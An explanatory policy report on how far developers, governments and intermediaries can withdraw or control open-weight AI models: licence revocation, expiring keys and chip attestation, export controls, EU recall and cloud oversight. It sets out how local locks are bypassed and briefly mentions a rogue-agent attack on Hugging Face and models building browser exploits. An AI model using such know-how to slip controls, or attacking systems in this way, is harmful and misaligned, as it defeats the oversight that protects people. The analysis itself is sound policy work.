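People also disagree about when a developer can end an open-source licence. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in opposing a Californian proposal that would have required developers to revoke licences in some circumstances. GitHub argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, because people need to know they can keep using the code they build on. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how these licences work, and that the AI models in question were not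 free software anyway.

GitHub is right that a developer using a standard open-source licence generally can't revoke the licence for everyone. The developer can act only against people who break its conditions. Kühn has a point about termination, since the GNU General Public License, one of the best-known open-source licences, ends the rights of anyone who breaks its conditions. But some popular licences have hardly any conditions to break.

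### California's 96-hour rule

For two months in 2026, California law required some developers to revoke licences. The state's AI Transparency Act requires developers to label the images, video and audio their systems produce with hidden, machine-readable data on which system made them and when. It does not require labels in text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

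Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces the original rule. If a developer knew that a licensee had modified its system so it could no longer add the label, the developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 and applied to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users.

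On 30 September a new law, Senate Bill 1000, replaced the rule with immediate effect. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets out a longer process:

1. A developer that knows an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it breaks the Act has 72 hours to do one of two things. It can end the licensee's authorisation or send the licensee a notice.
2. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or to stop using and distributing it, including any copies or modified versions. It must also tell the developer which it has done.
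3. If the developer gets no reply, or learns that the licensee has done neither, it must report the licensee to California's Attorney General.

The licensee now has 96 hours to fix an unlabelled system, and the developer no longer has to revoke the licence. If both sides use all their time, the system can stay in use for seven days after the developer discovers the problem. The new law also removes the threshold of a million users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026), so it applies to far more developers.

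For open-weight models, the important words are "knows" and "identifiable". The law expressly says developers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. If a photo-editing company advertises that it has removed the labels from an open-weight image model, the model's developer has to act once it finds out, but it will probably never find out about someone who does the same thing at home.

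Commenting on an August draft that still required termination, The Build called the licensing provisions "close to a no-op" for people who publish weights under permissive licences. That is about right for anonymous users, but it underestimates the effect on a company that modifies a model under its own name.

Another California rule may do more to limit the spread of modified copies. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer weights for download must not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the labels. This could remove a copy from a public repository, but not from the machines of people who already have it.

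### Can a developer build in an off switch?

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, discusses several ways to let people run a model on their own hardware while the developer keeps some control.

The simplest way to make access revocable is a time-limited licence key. The program that runs the model requires a valid key, and the developer issues a new one every month until it wants to end a user's access. If the weights are an ordinary file, the user can easily get around this by loading them into a program that doesn't require a key.

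Encrypting the weights makes the file useless without the key. Researchers have also trained models that perform well only when they receive a secret key along with the input. But a user who has the key can pass it on. And with ordinary encryption, the computer has to decrypt the weights before running the model, which gives the computer's owner a chance to copy them from memory.

Secure hardware is meant to prevent this. A typical system would work as follows:

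1. The chip has a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read.
2. It sends the developer a signed statement showing which program is running there.
3. If the developer approves, it sends a key that expires after a set time. The chip uses the key to decrypt the weights inside the sealed area.
4. To withdraw the model, the developer stops sending new keys.

Copies then stop working as their keys run out. If each key lasts L days and users renew on different days, spread evenly, the share of copies still working t days after a withdrawal is

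share still working = 1 − t/L

With 30-day keys, two thirds of the copies would still work after ten days. One-day keys would end access much faster, but a fault at the developer's end could stop every copy within a day, including those in hospitals. Even with one-day keys, cutting off access would take longer than the Fable 5 shutdown, which reached Willison in less than five hours.

Security is the bigger problem. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly sealed chips. Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights even once can publish a copy that never expires. Shevlane calls controlling local copies "an uphill struggle" and thinks developers can control a model much better on their own servers, where they can also see how people use it. He accepts that some products need a local copy, such as self-driving cars, which can't depend on a constant internet connection.

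A model with these locks is a restricted release, even if anyone can download the encrypted file. Users need approved chips and the developer's continuing permission to run it, and they can't freely examine or retrain it. If the locks work, the developer controls everyone's use of the model, so for accountability purposes it still has a single operator. If the locks fail, the model becomes open-weight without the developer having chosen that.

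The arrangement could suit a bank that wants to keep its prompts private and a developer that wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. It would appeal less to people who want open weights so that nobody can take the model away from them. After the Fable 5 shutdown, some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan, and a model with expiring keys has one too. Developers also can't add locks to weights that people have already downloaded.

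### How much would a withdrawal stop?

Suppose that a developer withdraws an open-weight model and that every compliant host, including the developer's own service, stops offering it on the same day. The effect depends on the share of use that passes through those hosts, s, and the share of that use that moves to another copy, m:

share of use stopped = s × (1 − m)

Both numbers probably differ for people who misuse the model. Someone planning a crime has more reason to self-host from the start, to avoid a host's logs and bans. Someone who loses a host halfway through a profitable fraud has more reason to find another copy than a student using the model to summarise articles.

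In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The model receives a million requests a day, of which 1% are harmful.

| | Ordinary requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Daily total before withdrawal | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Share through compliant hosts (s) | 90% | 40% |
| Share of those that move to another copy (m) | 5% | 50% |
| Requests stopped | 846,450 | 2,000 |
| Requests that continue | 143,550 | 8,000 |

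The withdrawal stops 85% of all requests but only 20% of the harmful ones, so the harmful share rises from 1% to just over 5%. Nearly 95% of the remaining requests are still harmless, and the remaining users would include hospitals and law firms that self-host to protect confidential information.

After a developer withdraws a model, people without technical skill could still misuse it through services that run it for them. IEEE Spectrum describes dozens of "undressing" services, many of them built on open image generators, that people can find through Google and pay for by credit card. A business that exists to make such images is unlikely to shut down just because a developer has withdrawn the model it uses.

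Withdrawal stops more misuse if most of the misuse is opportunistic. If 90% of harmful requests went through compliant hosts and only a fifth of those moved elsewhere, withdrawal would stop 72% of all harmful requests.

Withdrawing a model from hosts also works better when the model is large, because fewer people can run their own copy. Almost anyone can run Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an ordinary gaming computer, but few people who lost access to a hosted Kimi K3 could afford the hardware to run it themselves. If 10% of the harmful requests on compliant hosts moved elsewhere instead of 50%, and the other figures in the table stayed the same, the withdrawal would stop 36% of all harmful requests instead of 20%. It would not affect the 60% that never went through a compliant host.

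Even when revocation stops requests to one model, users may send them to another. When Anthropic investigated the report that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, it found that all eight other models it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could do the same exploit task.

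## What can a government ban still reach?

Unlike a developer, a government can make it a crime to keep a copy of a model, and it can give orders to companies that have no contract with the developer. But officials still have to find the people who break a ban, and how easily they can do that depends on what the ban forbids.

### What a ban can forbid

| Forbidden act | Whom the ban binds | How officials would notice a breach | Does it work without a single operator? |
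|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the model as a service | Developers and hosts | The service has to advertise to find customers | Mostly, for companies within the country's reach |
| Publishing the weights | Developers, including people who make derivative models | The release is public | Only before release |
| Hosting or distributing copies | Repositories and anyone who shares files | Searches of public sites, complaints | Partly, because private sharing continues |
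| Using the model in government or business | Agencies, contractors and companies | Audits, purchasing records, reports from staff | Mostly, because organisations can give their staff orders |
| Possessing the weights | Everyone with a copy | Usually only when police search a device | It covers private copies, but police will find few of them |

Bans on use by public bodies are the easiest to introduce. In February 2025, for example, Australia told its government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. A civil servant who ignores such an order can lose their job, and the agency's technicians can check what is on its machines. The ban is harder to enforce on products from outside suppliers, who may not say which model their products use.

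A ban on publishing weights is easy to police because there is no point in publishing them secretly. But by the time officials notice a breach, other people have the files. Punishing the developer may deter others, but it doesn't undo the release.

Any of these bans also has to define which models it covers. A law that named Kimi K3 might not cover a fine-tuned and renamed version, and the best tests for recognising derivative models still miss many of them. A law could instead ban every model with a certain ability, such as breaking into networks unaided. This would cover derivatives, but people who download a model couldn't tell whether they were breaking the law without knowing what it can do.

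### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data DeepSeek's app collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

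The order did not cover R1's weights, which people in Italy could still download from Hugging Face. The Garante was worried about personal data going to DeepSeek, and a firm that runs R1 on its own server sends DeepSeek nothing, so a ban on the service was enough. It would have been nearly useless for limiting what people could do with the model.

### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

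The UK government targeted possession in its Crime and Policing Bill, which it introduced in February 2025 and the House of Commons passed that June. The bill makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The words "made or adapted" narrow the offence. Owning an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not be an offence, because it is a general image generator, even though some people misuse it. A version fine-tuned to produce images of a particular victim would be covered. This protects artists and researchers, but prosecutors must prove what the tool was for. The file's name, its training images and the website it came from would often show this.

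A possession offence applies even to copies people downloaded before the law existed, if they keep them after it takes effect, and it does not depend on the developer, a host or a repository. It also helps when police find the tool but cannot prove the suspect made images with it. But police will seldom find the tool by looking for it. They are more likely to come across it on a computer they seized for another reason, such as a report that the owner was sharing illegal images.

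This approach is hard to extend to general-purpose models. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to own a tool made for abusing children, but the government still had to propose exceptions in November 2025 to let approved AI developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce child abuse images. People with legitimate reasons to own a copy of a model like Kimi K3 would vastly outnumber the criminals.

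### Why the US could restrict a hosted model

American attempts to restrict AI models have mostly relied on export controls, which limit what people may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

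The government used these rules in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He describes three things that such a control might cover:

- **The weights.** These fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so the control would mainly affect the company's own foreign employees.
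- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack tool might count.
- **Any use of the running model.** The June order appeared to go this far, and it is the hardest of the three to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

Commerce imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to consult the public first.

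Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the letter was lawful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the regulations do not treat sharing an ordinary finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though people can work backwards from the program to something like its source code.

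Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law. Rozenshtein points out that the House evidently thought existing law did not do this.

The order worked despite its uncertain legal basis because Anthropic ran every copy and chose to obey within hours. For an open-weight model, Commerce would have a weaker legal case, and nobody could carry out the order.

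### How export law treats published weights

The US government considered restricting open-weight models in 2024 and decided against it. A Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, compared the extra risks of publishing weights with the benefits. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes the agency's conclusion that the government should not restrict these models "at this time". The agency recommended that officials keep watching for risks that would justify restrictions.

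In January 2025, the Biden administration added some model weights to the list of export-controlled technology. The rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that it excluded open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before anyone could learn much about how it worked.

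*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion because it left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A company would have needed a licence to send its secret weights to one customer in some countries, but not to publish similar weights for anyone in the world to download. The exclusion is odd if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from foreign rivals, but makes more sense as an admission that a licence requirement for public downloads would be unenforceable.

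The regulations also have a general exception for software that is already widely available, which fits published weights well. Congress could change this. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader law that would have banned AI model imports from China and exports to China, including open-source models, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. Such a law would raise questions about free speech.

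*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning the places where a government can still block something people need.

Chips are a good candidate for a ban because a developer needs many of them to train its next model. Moonshot AI usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay future open-weight models but would not affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

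### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the US government threatened to punish the company. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. According to CTech, he said the company had used Claude Fable 5 to develop K3 and had switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also said it had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used similar systems in Thailand.

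Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and an Entity List designation were both possible. The Commerce Department was already investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips, as The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* reported.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said that companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Some Americans were sceptical too. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. The dates also raise a doubt about Fable 5's role, because the June shutdown limited public access to less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but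 it had little time to build a whole model on them.

The threats became mixed up with a wider argument over whether to ban open-weight models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration, saying that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for such a ban every three to five months. Anthropic's published position is milder. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the company supports open models where the risks are limited, but wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against restrictions.

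Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop American companies from downloading and running Kimi K3. Suppliers need a licence to provide American technology to the foreign companies on the list, so Moonshot would find it harder to buy chips. Financial sanctions could go further by stopping Americans from doing business with Moonshot, including large hosts that need a commercial agreement to offer K3. Even then, a host might argue that weights are "informational materials", which the law behind many US sanctions protects.

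By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on the list for distilling American models and publishing the results, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response, in which some measures restricted what government bodies could buy and American companies made their models harder to distil. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that might expose the model's reasoning.

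The government added seven companies to the Entity List in late November. It said they might divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not say they had done so. Six are linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm. The seventh is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, but the government did not give that as its reason for the listing.

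The government may not publish a listing soon after agencies approve it. In June 2026, Malay Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report that a committee of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the list the year before, and that the government had still not published the decision.

China may have more power over these models than the United States does, because most leading open-weight developers are in China. Uren describes reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including new open-weight models. The government has promoted AI as a global public good, but he doubts it will stay comfortable with companies publishing models that anyone can use for serious hacking. It also has experience checking models before release, and more than 700 had gone through its filing process for public services by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls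 Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

A Chinese ban on publishing weights would bind Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba before they released anything, which no American ban can do. But neither American threats nor whatever Beijing was considering in July stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

### Can Brussels order a recall?

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". This power appears stronger than any in American law. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

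Article 93 provides for a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, and the Act's introductory text lists direct download as one way of putting a model on the market. A foreign developer whose open-weight model poses systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission should have a contact there.

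The three measures mean very different things for an open-weight model:

| Measure | A model that only its developer runs | A model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Block some customers, countries or uses | Change the developer's own service and any contracts with hosts |
| Withdraw | Stop offering the model | Delete the developer's download page and stop supplying new customers |
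| Recall | Switch the model off | Ask everyone with a copy to delete it |

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than for models. It describes a recall as a measure that aims to get a system back, take it out of service or disable it. The word "aims" suggests that a developer that has published its weights must make a serious attempt but need not succeed. A fine for failing to get back every public copy would probably not survive a challenge in the EU's courts.

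The Commission could still order the developer to close its own service, delete its public copies and tell every host with which it has a contract to stop hosting the model. The developer could also be required to warn users publicly and publish the files' digital fingerprints, so that repositories could search for exact copies. An order that listed these steps and set a deadline for each would be much easier to enforce than an order to "recall the model".

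An order under Article 93 applies only to the provider, so an independent repository or a student with a copy would have no duty to comply. A company that modifies the model may become a provider itself, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes far less. National authorities have separate powers over products built on the model and could force a European company to take an unsafe one off the market.

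### The House shutdown bill

A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems. It would apply to systems that the department considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that the government could also restrict a model without shutting it down. Like the liability bills, this one will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it.

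Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face. Such an order could have helped there, because OpenAI was running all the agents and could have stopped them. But the attack is a poor guide to cases involving open-weight models. If the same agents had been running K3 on a hundred rented servers, the department would have had to identify those servers and send orders to the companies that owned them. An order to Moonshot would have achieved nothing, even if Moonshot had wanted to help.

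Like a developer's withdrawal, an order against all copies of a model would mainly stop honest users, including businesses that use the model to defend their networks. An order against particular machines would be slower but do much less damage.

### The case against bans

Opponents argue that bans take useful models away from honest people, such as the Hugging Face staff who investigated the July attack. Mishcon de Reya adds that professionals use open models to analyse sensitive data, do regulated work and carry out authorised security tests. American companies also choose Chinese models because they are cheap. A ban could exempt approved researchers and defenders, but a company under attack might not have time to apply for approval.

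Just Security argues that export controls on a model would end its open release, because the developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it to keep it from people in certain countries. Someone could still steal the files or get them through a middleman, and the controls would not prevent domestic misuse. Just Security favors assessing each model separately and releasing the most dangerous ones only to vetted researchers.

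MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning all open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but argues that the government should ban individual models that fail a safety assessment. He thinks this narrower ban could be enforced because most people would need Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and US law can bind all of these companies. A banned model might still circulate underground, as stolen credit cards do, but he expects ordinary businesses to avoid it.

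MacCarthy also points out that gun bans are worth having even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is limited, because a gun smuggler has to move every gun, while one person with a copy of a model can supply any number of others. Like withdrawal, a ban would work best on very large models, because many of the companies that could rent out the chips needed to run them would refuse to do so. For a model that runs on a laptop, a ban would mostly depend on people choosing to obey it.

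A national ban also has little effect on other countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and advertised it as a model without borders, which they see as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, but the order gave the company a selling point. Chinese open-weight models were already popular. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, they made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the government had trouble keeping the June controls in place because comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

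Some invented numbers show why one country can do so little about publication. Suppose that n developers, each in a different country, can build a model with some dangerous ability, and that each has a probability p of publishing the weights within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of publishing a powerful model, the chance that at least one does is 83%. If one country bans publication and its developer obeys, the chance falls to 76%. If three countries do so and the developer in each obeys, it falls to 51%.

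MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and users are the real difficulty, and he wants the United States to seek an agreement with China. Such an agreement would currently cover nearly all developers of the most capable open-weight models. Even a temporary agreement would be useful, since a year's delay would give people who defend computer networks more time to prepare.

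## Can hosts, cloud firms and online services replace the missing operator?

A ban on a published model works mostly through the companies that people need to get or run it. Those companies can also act without a ban, and each has some of the powers a single operator would have.

| Intermediary | What it can normally see | What it can refuse | How a user avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Uploaded files, uploaders' accounts, downloads | To offer a model | Gets the files from another site or another person |
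| Commercial host | Inputs, outputs, customers' accounts | A request, a customer or a model | Switches hosts or self-hosts |
| Cloud firm | Who rents which machines, and for how long | To rent out machines | Uses another firm, a reseller or their own hardware |
| Chip maker | The first buyer of its chips | To sell to a buyer | Buys second-hand or smuggled chips |
| Payment company | Payer, payee and amount | To handle a customer's or a business's payments | Pays another way, such as with cryptocurrency |
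| Website or online tool | What the agent does there | An action or an account | Makes the agent look like a person, or uses another site |

A commercial host comes closest to replacing the missing operator, because it runs the model for its customers. Its main weakness is competition. A host that checks identities and keeps logs may lose business to one that does neither, and anyone with enough servers can start a new host.

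Still, many people who misuse open-weight models depend on services such as the "undressing" websites. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, cites a lawsuit's count of more than 200 million visits to such sites in the first half of 2024. Each site needs servers and a way to take payments, so several companies could stop it.

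### Repositories and California's new duty

A repository can remove a model, but it normally can't see how people use copies they have already downloaded. Large repositories also have too many models to check by hand. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 80 working years, so moderators have to rely on automatic scans and complaints. Both can miss files with misleading names, which is how users got thousands of models that Civitai had banned onto Hugging Face.

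From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will require repositories to refuse some models. The bill confusingly calls these sites "GenAI hosting platforms", though its definition covers sites that offer weights or source code for download, not companies that only run models for customers. The definition is missing a word, but it appears to cover any site, however small, from which a Californian can download a model, whether free or paid.

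Such a site must not "knowingly make available" a system that fails to add the hidden labels California requires in AI-generated images, video and audio. The state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation. For developers and large social media platforms, each day counts as a separate violation under the bill, so 30 days would cost $150,000. That clause doesn't cover repositories, so one that keeps a single noncompliant model online for a month might owe only $5,000, although a court could count the violations differently.

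Because Senate Bill 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users, even a hobbyist who publishes a modified image generator now has to provide for labels. A repository that knows the hobbyist has not done so may have to take the model down.

A repository may find it hard to tell from the weights alone whether a system complies, because the label is often data that a separate program attaches after the model has made the picture. A rule that covers only repositories that act "knowingly" also gives them a reason not to look. A specific complaint would make ignorance harder to claim, and a cautious repository might make every uploader promise that the model complies.

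Even a compliant model's pictures may end up without labels. SB 1000's author, quoted by the Assembly Committee, accepts that some marking methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attacks, or even file compression. A user who has the weights can also run them without the labelling program. The rule is therefore likely to do more to make labels normal on popular models than to expose people who want to hide where a picture came from.

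### What a cloud firm can notice

People who self-host on rented servers have no host to monitor them, but the cloud firm that rents out the servers could do some of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud firms concentrate on large deployments, because a customer running thousands of agents can do much more damage than one running a single agent, and needs enough chips for the firm to notice. The firm could then ask for proof that the customer has measures such as activity logs.

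A large bill doesn't show what the customer is doing, though. Without reading the data, a cloud firm would have trouble telling a thousand agents that answer customers' emails from a thousand that write scams. Some serious misuse is also cheap. GLM-5.3 built attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which would hardly stand out among a cloud firm's ordinary bills.

Checking customers' identities is less intrusive, and it helps investigators later even if the firm notices nothing at the time. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud firms and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The firms and resellers would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address and payment details, according to the consultancy Ankura (2024).

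The proposal also required cloud firms to report any foreign customer whose work could result in a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2024) notes that this duty applied when a firm knew of such work or was aware of a high probability of it. A firm could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs.

But the reporting duty applied to training, so someone who rented a server to run Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI has already trained, would not have triggered it. The identity check would have covered that person only if they were foreign. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

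Some identity checks have come through chip export licences instead. Since January 2026, the US government has reviewed some exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming refusal as it did before. To qualify, exporters must meet strict conditions, including customer checks and safeguards on remote access (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

### The US rule on data centres with Chinese customers

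The newest American rule also uses data centres. In May, the Commerce Department's export-control agency issued guidance confirming that Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, even for offices or data centres outside China (BIS (2026)). But they could still rent the same chips. The agency had said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

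A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is based in one of these places. BIS says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

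Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so this is equivalent to about 760 of them.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by dividing a Chinese customer's work between two linked sites.
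- An owner who starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips may need a new licence, even though the chips have not moved.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027.

The agency is accepting comments until 19 January, so it may still change the threshold or the way data centres add up their use.

The rule will do little to control copies of existing models. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3 should fall well below the threshold, even if they are much faster than the H100. A company could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate.

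The rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered rather than on what it does, so a European fraudster can rent as before. But data centres will have to find out who owns their customers, and those records could help in investigations unrelated to China.

### Could the chips check for themselves?

A chip maker normally knows who first bought its chips but little about what happened to them afterward. Export paperwork can also be unreliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a US case in which a network used false shipping documents to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Some researchers therefore want the chips themselves to provide evidence of how they are used.

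Part of the technology exists. Intel and AMD both sell processors with trusted execution environments, the kind of sealed area that a developer could use to lock its weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how an outsider can check what is running inside, a process called remote attestation. It usually works like this:

1. The outsider sends the machine a random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
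2. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program that it loaded into the sealed area.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.

This is good evidence that the machine started an approved program, if the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has extracted the key. It is weaker evidence of what happened afterwards, because an attacker might exploit a flaw in an approved program to take it over. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a research prototype, TALOS, that keeps checking a program while it runs and prevents anyone from cloning it.

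Large models run mainly on AI accelerators, but most of these sealed areas are in ordinary processors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites tests of DeepSeek models in which accelerators were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors. Nvidia has extended the protection to some of its AI chips, but the software must also protect data moving between the processor and the accelerator.

Using attestation to enforce rules against an unwilling owner is much further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 chip-level mechanisms by how ready they are. Most of the ready ones help with monitoring or paperwork. Off-switches, meters that count a chip's calculations, licences that the chip enforces, and attestation strong enough for regulators all still need research.

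FlexHEG, one of the more ambitious proposals, would put an AI chip and a second processor inside a tamper-proof case. The second processor would check that the chip's owner was following agreed rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes starting with three such rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only as registered copies, and chips would check in regularly with a licensing authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some abilities rather than shut down. Machines without an internet connection could use a licence that expires unless someone renews it.

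The requirement for registered copies is hard to reconcile with open release, because a developer that publishes weights has deliberately let everyone make copies. Enforcing the rule would require encrypting the weights, which would bring back the single operator in another form. Recording training runs is easier to reconcile with open weights, but it does not show what users do with the finished model.

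Old chips are another problem. If the world's total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the checks, the share without them would halve every year, falling to an eighth after three years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares this to phasing out leaded petrol, which also took years. But the amount of unchecked computing power would hardly fall until the old chips wore out, and someone planning a crime needs only a little of it.

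### Payment companies

Payment companies can pressure businesses that the law barely covers, as they did with Civitai. Few businesses can do without card payments, so a threat from a processor can work faster than a lawsuit.

Payment companies can act quickly, but they see amounts and names, not prompts, so they have to judge a business as a whole and may cut off lawful work along with the abuse. Someone whose model disappears as a result may have nobody to appeal to. Payment companies also have little influence over a person who runs a free model at home and sells nothing.

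Online services can be more useful when an AI agent tries to move money, because a bank can stop the transfer without knowing which model is behind it. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial institutions could accept only agents that carry identifiers from operators they trust.

### One payment with an agent identifier

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's requests that shows which agent, and possibly whose, is acting. Suppose that a small firm runs an open-weight model on its own server and wants its agent to pay bills. The measures that Chan and colleagues describe could fit together as follows:

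1. The firm registers the agent with a certifying organisation, which checks the firm's identity and issues a certificate. The firm's server holds a secret key that matches it.
2. The agent asks the bank to pay a $5,000 invoice. It sends the certificate with the request, plus a digital signature that only the secret key can produce.
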